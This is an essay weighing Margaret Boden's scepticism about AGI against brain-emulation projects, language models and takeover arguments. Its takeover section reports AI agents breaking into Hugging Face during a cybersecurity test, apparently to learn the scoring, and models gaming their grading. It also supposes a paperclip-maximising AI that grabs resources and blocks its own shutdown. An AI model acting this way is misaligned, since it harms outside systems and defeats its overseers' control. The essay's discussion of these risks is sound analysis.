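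The visual model partly supports Boden. As Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, its makers assumed a task for the circuit and adjusted the unknown values until the model performed it, rather than deriving those values from the wiring. They therefore needed a hypothesis about function, as Boden would have insisted, and with a different task they might have had to fit the values again. But the hypothesis concerned only one task, and an optimisation algorithm found the values.

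In March 2026 the company Eon Systems went much further when its chief executive, Andregg (2026), announced in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* a simulated fly brain that controlled a virtual body with "91% behavior accuracy". The model covers more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. It was built from the connections between neurons, their strengths as estimated from the number of synapses, a list of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and a very simple model of a neuron. The model falls short of what Zanichelli and colleagues call a minimal brain emulation, which also requires neurons with internal structure, connections that grow and disappear, and interacting systems of chemical signals.

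The claim quickly drew objections, including the essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*. Two weeks after the announcement, other researchers showed that a network based on a worm's wiring could also steer a virtual fly, as The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports. A virtual fly's lifelike movement is therefore weak evidence that anyone has copied a fly's brain.

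Researchers have mapped only tiny fractions of mammal brains in full detail. The largest piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the whole, with some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its neurons. Nobody has yet recorded the activity of more than 90% of an animal's neurons individually and simultaneously, even in the worm. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human brain emulation a few decades away.

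All this supports Boden's view that emulation will not produce AGI soon. It gives less support to her reason, because the missing knowledge concerns how cells and synapses behave. Kording and colleagues propose to obtain it through machine learning. They would train a program on detailed images of tissue and measurements of its responses, until it could predict the responses from the images alone. Such paired data hardly exist yet. Kording and colleagues suggest starting with the retina, where failure would count against the whole approach. If the method works, it will supply something like Sandberg and Bostrom's f without any theory of the mind.

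### The Human Brain Project

Boden's other target was the European Union's Human Brain Project, which began in 2013. Its founder, Henry Markram, said it could reconstruct and simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade. Boden complained that the project sidelined questions of psychological function. She told Else that it was studying which cells connect with what and which chemicals are diffusing, and that some of its own neuroscientists were disappointed.

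Many scientists shared this concern. When the project's leaders cut much of its cognitive neuroscience research in 2014, 18 laboratories left and hundreds of researchers signed a letter of protest. But Boden's criticism was somewhat out of date when her book appeared. By November 2015 the project had replaced its leadership, promised to include cognitive neuroscience, and chosen four new projects in cognitive and systems neuroscience, according to Scientific American's *Troubled Billion-Euro Brain Project Secures Another 3 Years' Funding*.

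The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 without simulating a whole human brain. By then it had received €607 million of a promised €1 billion, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. It produced detailed maps of at least 200 brain regions, a research platform called EBRAINS, and computer models of individual patients' brains. A trial with 356 participants is testing whether these models can guide epilepsy surgery. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac, a member of the project, said, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain."

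Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024), in *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, an evaluation for the European Commission, were much more positive. They praised the project for reviving research that starts from behaviour and function, but judged that work linking the microscopic level to behaviour was still at an early stage. The outcome fits Boden's scepticism but does not prove her explanation. The project suffered from quarrels and changes of direction and never had the data for an emulation, so it could not show whether one built without a psychological theory would have worked.

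### Learning without a theory

Trained language models are a better test of Boden's main premise, because their developers neither copied a brain nor programmed a theory of one. A model's connection strengths start out random, and as it learns to predict text, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts them to make the correct prediction more likely. The developers don't program in definitions of things like promises or jokes. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had nearly the same design as GPT-2 from the year before, but it had 175 billion adjustable values instead of 1.5 billion and learned from much more text. GPT-3 was far better at picking up a new task from a few examples.

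Its successors can converse, explain puns and answer many questions that take common sense, though unreliably. No one had a complete theory of any of these abilities beforehand, and there still isn't one. Chalmers had similarly argued that because evolution, an unintelligent process, produced human intelligence, producing intelligence does not require understanding it.

The mistake in the virtual-machine argument is to assume that somebody has to design the virtual machine. More computing power only speeds up a program that a person wrote, but it can help a training process find a better program. Hardware therefore contributed much more than Boden allowed, but developers also needed powerful ideas, including an efficient way to adjust the connections, a network design that suited modern chips, and methods of training models on people's ratings of their answers. These ideas were mainly about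 learning and did not amount to a theory of human psychology.

A defender of Boden could point out that the models learned from human writing, which is full of the products of human psychology, so the developers could use what they were unable to explain. This is true, and it may be why progress has been slower in robotics, which has no comparable store of recorded experience to learn from. But the developers still built the models without a theory of the mind.

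Her defenders' main reply is that these systems perform tasks without having human-like intelligence. An example from Zanichelli and colleagues supports this reply. A language model trained on one person's diary could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary did not mention, it would probably invent one. A true emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

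This reply is good if "human-level AI" means a system that works the way a human mind does. Language models do not meet that standard, and without a theory of the mind it would be hard to tell whether any system did. But the reply defends a claim about psychology, not the forecast, because AGI requires only that a machine match what people can do. Even the claim about psychology needs qualifying, since a successful emulation would work like a human mind whether or not anyone could explain it.

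The diary example also suggests a version of Boden's claim that does bear on the forecast. Zanichelli and colleagues expect such a model to fail in new situations because it has learned the patterns in the text but not their causes. If the same is true of models trained on most of what people have written, they should keep making mistakes about what is relevant, however much more they learn, until someone supplies the missing theory. The rise in scores on everyday reasoning since 2024 is evidence against this, but the failures on questions such as the one about the car wash mean it could still be true.

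## Takeover, motives and the dangers Boden accepted

In 2016, Boden didn't fear an AI takeover, because she thought no machine would be intelligent enough to attempt one. Sceptics therefore see no existential risk in AI, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. But Boden also wrote in the chapter that worry about AI's long-term safety "isn't wholly out of place", and she accepted several dangers that don't depend on superintelligence.

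### Precautions against a small chance

Boden attributes one argument for precautions to both believers and sceptics. Even if the chance of a catastrophe is tiny, the loss would be so great that people should act now to prevent it. In its simplest form, a precaution is worthwhile if

reduction in probability × size of the loss > cost of the precaution

Suppose AI has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone, and that a $1 billion research programme would cut this chance by a tenth, or 1 in 100,000. With 8 billion people alive, the programme would save 80,000 lives on average, at $12,500 each. If preventing one death is worth $10 million, roughly what American regulators assume, the programme would be worthwhile even if it reduced the risk by only 1 in 80 million. If future generations count too, and there might be 10¹⁶ future people, a reduction of 1 in 100 trillion would be enough.

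The problem with those last figures is that nobody can tell a risk of 1 in 80 million from one of 1 in 80 billion, yet the recommendation depends on the difference. Philosophers call the extreme case "Pascal's mugging". An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to bring you a fortune tomorrow. You don't believe it, but the stranger can keep raising the offer until its size outweighs your doubt. A rule that tells you to hand over the wallet is flawed. Tiny probabilities can also count against a safety programme, since it might have some minute chance of speeding up dangerous AI.

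This objection doesn't help Boden much, because her view was only a bet, and her doubts about AGI don't make the probability of catastrophe tiny. Someone who is 95% sure that AGI won't arrive this century, and thinks there would be a 1 in 20 chance of catastrophe if it did, should put the risk at 1 in 400, which is higher than some risks people insure their homes against.

A long wait for AGI would not settle the matter either. In *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (January 2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, argued that learning AGI is 200 years away would be little comfort if safe AGI were 250 years away.

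### Machines that want nothing

Boden gave a second reason for not expecting a takeover when she spoke to the British Academy Review (Boden, 2018, *Thinking intelligently about artificial intelligence*). She said that robots "won't want to" take over, because they want nothing and only do what people design them to do. If this argument is sound, it matters more than the first, because it would still hold if she lost her bet and AGI arrived.

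Boden gave the full version in a lecture at Cambridge that June, and adapted it for the magazine Aeon. *Robot says* begins with Henry James's novella *The Beast in the Jungle*. Its hero, John Marcher, believes that something sets him apart from other people but cannot work out what. He is helpful and considerate to his friend May Bartram for years, and learns only at the end that she never really mattered to him. Boden argues that, similarly, nothing matters to an AI system. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recommended the essay in 2023, under the title *The robots won't take over because they couldn't care less*, as very relevant to current AI.

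The abstract of the lecture, Boden (2018), in *Public Lecture by Professor Margaret Boden*, supplies the first three steps below, and the essay's conclusion about takeover requires the fourth:

1. Caring depends on having needs. People share most of their needs, and they accept their individual goals only in relation to them.
2. Computers have no needs.
3. Computers therefore have no real goals, and nothing matters to them.
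4. Machines would take over only if they wanted to.
5. Machines will therefore not take over.

The New York Times obituary *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (2025) quoted her remark that a computer's goals "are empty of feeling".

The second premise is plausible for the computers of 2018, but Boden also needs it to hold for future ones. The psychiatrist David Silbersweig accepted her contrast between human drives and programmed goals but denied that it had to be permanent. According to the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Robots won't take over because of their lack of emotions*, he argued that subjective experience depends on biological and functional mechanisms, so something non-human might have a version of it, though this would be hard to verify. Boden's own theory makes this reply hard to reject. If the mind is a virtual machine that a computer could in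 principle run, it is unclear why needs would be the one part the computer could not run.

She could answer that only a living body has needs, because only a living thing must keep itself going. The science writer Philip Ball comes close to this argument in *Sorry Geoffrey Hinton, but AI isn't conscious*, a tribute published in The New World a year after her death. Ball sides with the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who says that living systems have "skin in the game" because they actively maintain themselves. But Ball and Seth are arguing that current AI is not conscious, and the article does not defend Boden's claim about takeover. Seth also thinks that what a brain does may be inseparable from what it is made of, which is hard to reconcile with Boden's view of the mind as a virtual machine.

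### Harm without desire

The fourth premise is the weakest, because a machine can do great harm in pursuit of a goal without wanting anything. Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It can make more with more metal and energy, so it takes all it can get, including what people need to live, without hating them. It would make fewer if someone switched it off, so it prevents that too. Control over resources is useful for almost any goal, so a machine could seek it without craving power.

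Neither Bostrom nor Kurzweil appears to have published a reply to Boden's chapter. MIRI answered similar claims by the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the philosopher John Searle before Boden made her 2018 argument. Brooks had dismissed fears of malevolent AI, arguing that nobody was close to building a machine with feelings and a will. Searle had argued that a machine without consciousness has no real motives and so could not set out to destroy anyone.

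Searle denied that Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, literally played chess, since it was not conscious of anything. MIRI replied that if you were trapped on a giant chessboard where a robotic knight steered by Deep Blue might crush you, you would care how good its moves were, not whether it was really playing. MIRI also cites faulty trading software that cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. Neither example is close to a takeover, but both show that a machine's effects depend on what it does and how well it does it.

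The computer scientist Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, gives a general reason to expect trouble from badly specified goals. A system that controls *n* variables but has an objective that depends on only *k* of them will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. Suppose a program sets the speed of a car and has to minimise journey time. Thirty kilometres takes 30 minutes at 60 km/h but 10 minutes at 180 km/h, so the program chooses 180 km/h, because the passengers' safety is not part of its objective.

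*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* points out that this is not obvious for every objective. It is likely when the system has to make a quantity as large or small as possible, but may not be when an ordinary value will do. As the title indicates, though, some objectives are dangerous even when the system only has to keep a quantity steady.

Boden's 2016 chapter includes Russell's point and compares the danger to a fisherman's wish that comes true in a way he did not intend. In the British Academy interview, right after saying that machines want nothing, she added that they might find solutions "which don't suit us". If so, only the machine's ability determines whether an unwelcome solution becomes a catastrophe. Her second reason therefore depends on her first, that machines will not be intelligent enough, and offers little reassurance if the first is wrong.

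Peter Hankins, who writes the blog Conscious Entities, criticised Boden by name. He agreed that no existing computer has anything like human motivation, but found her explanation unconvincing. She seemed to suggest that motives come from social life. Hankins asked whether a child who grew up alone would then have no more motives than a computer, and why computers could not become social. He also thought she had neglected the possibility that machines could do harm without human motives. Learning systems, he wrote, already found ways to cheat that their designers had not foreseen, and a self-driving car might avoid collisions by forcing everyone else off the road. He considered the paperclip story a bit of a stretch. Two years earlier he had been closer to Boden's view, writing in his post *It's not Intelligence* (2016) that AIs would need "desires, plans, and intentions" to take over.

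A reader who agreed with Boden replied to Hankins that most unforeseen behaviour makes a program useless, and that testing would improve as fast as the machines did. This is the most promising defence of her position, because it explains why badly specified goals might cause many small failures but no takeover.

The events of July 2026 count against it. OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents' main motive, inferred from what they did and wrote, seemed to be to learn how the test's scoring worked. The agents did not have to care about their scores, in Boden's sense, to attack another company's computers. The incident doesn't show that they would seek lasting power, but their unforeseen behaviour was competent and affected systems outside the test.

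Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, Forbes Australia reported in November 2026. He worries that training rewards models for scoring well instead of for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. This is one expert's forecast, and Boden would surely have disputed the date. But her argument about motives does not rebut his concern, because the danger he describes comes from what training rewards and does not require machines to have needs.

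### Companions and dignity

The claim that machines cannot care is far more relevant to artificial companions, which Boden had discussed in the 2016 chapter. Marcher failed May through lack of concern, not lack of help, and a machine companion would fail in the same way.

Her argument starts from the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which rises from food and safety through love and belonging to esteem, then to fulfilling one's potential. She places dignity on the fourth level, with esteem. In her view, some relationships, such as caring for a child or a frail parent, should consist of one person attending to another. A computer can produce the right words but cannot care about the person who hears them. Relying too heavily on computer "carers" would therefore betray that person's dignity, even if the machines supplied food, medicine and conversation without fault. Velcro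 City's *Cold equations in the care vacuum* quotes her recalling that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum said much the same in 1976. He called it "simply obscene" to substitute a computer where a role involves respect, understanding and love.

Boden told Bealing that she had no problem with a care-home robot that played music or entertained people. She objected to a companion meant for "emotionally sensible conversations". She anticipated the reply that a lonely person is better off with a machine than with nobody. Leaving someone alone is terrible too, she said, but she did not think it was worse than giving them such a companion. In the lecture she accepted that cultures differ about which relationships have to be between people.

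The argument is convincing when a machine replaces a person who would otherwise have been there. A care home that dismisses its staff and buys robots has decided that its residents can do without anyone's concern, whatever the residents think of the robots. The argument is less convincing for someone who has no visitors, knows that the companion is a machine and likes talking to it. Overruling that person's choice could also violate their dignity, and Boden gives no reason to think that silence would be at least as good for them.

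The blog Velcro City agrees with much of Boden's essay but argues that the danger lies in designers' unexamined priorities, which take the place of the concern that machines lack. Its example is Universal Credit, a British benefits system that the blog considers dehumanising even though little of the system was automated.

### Jobs, attacks and weapons

Boden also warned about unemployment, privacy, cyber security and autonomous weapons. She rejected the comforting comparison between AI and the Industrial Revolution, telling Bealing that AI would create fewer jobs than it displaced and that the new ones would go to well-educated people. O'Connell reports that she also feared young professionals who relied on AI would not learn to handle the hardest cases. A universal basic income did not reassure her, because wealth was collecting in a few companies that might not pay all their taxes, and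 because people without work might not lead satisfying lives.

The evidence so far fits her worry about wealth better than her forecast about jobs. In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the United States. According to the International Business Times, this put 2026 on track to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929. The figure does not show how much of the fall AI caused, or how many people it has put out of work.

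Later events support her warning about cyber security. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI tools. It said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. Boden had this sort of danger in mind, since ordinary criminals can cause it with machines well short of AGI.

Boden worried about weapon systems that choose to destroy targets as well as find them, and about governments, groups or "crazy individuals" who might use them without restraint. The chapter also includes a story about a Cold War false alarm involving a leap-year error and a recommended strike. In the nearest documented incident, which was less dramatic, a new American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon on 5 October 1960 and registered them as a possible missile attack. *The Evolution of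 US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, an official history by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, reports that the system predicted no points of impact and that both the air-defence and the bomber commands treated the alarm as false. It mentions neither a leap year nor a recommended strike. Other accounts describe something closer to panic, as Wright (2015) notes in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, but they agree that the cause was the moon, which the radar's designers had not considered.

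A later incident supports her point better. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) describes how an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the US national security adviser, on 9 November 1979 with news of 250 Soviet missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning the president when a third call reported that other warning systems showed no launches. Software for simulating an attack had sent simulated data to the live displays. More false alerts followed in 1980, and the Pentagon blamed two of them on a 46-cent chip. The defence secretary then told the president to expect more, but promised that "human safeguards" would prevent disaster. The political scientist Scott Sagan doubts this, because officials might have reacted differently during a crisis.

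Human safeguards also need time to work. In the war on Iran that began in February 2026, the American military's AI-enabled Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek. That is an average of one every 86 seconds, although many people may have been checking targets at once. One strike killed about 120 children at a school. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, while Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. People reportedly made the final decisions, so Maven was not the fully autonomous weapon Boden feared. But if the press reports are right, requiring a person's approval offers less protection than it seems to.

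### A useful mistake

Boden thought the Singularity debate had done good despite being mistaken. In the abstract of her 2015 lecture, she credited worries about an "illusory" Singularity with "waking up the AI community" to real dangers. Calum Chace's blog reports that she was pleased with the press coverage of warnings by Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates. It also reports that her audience disputed much of the lecture but widely agreed with her about the threat of unemployment. Boden welcomed the research on keeping AI safe and beneficial that Musk funded with $10 million after the Puerto Rico conference.

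Her welcome was consistent with her scepticism, because research on making machines do what people intend is useful whether or not machines ever become superintelligent. It is harder to reconcile with what she said in 2018, because anyone reassured by the idea that machines have no desires would have had less reason to fund research into what machines might do even without them.
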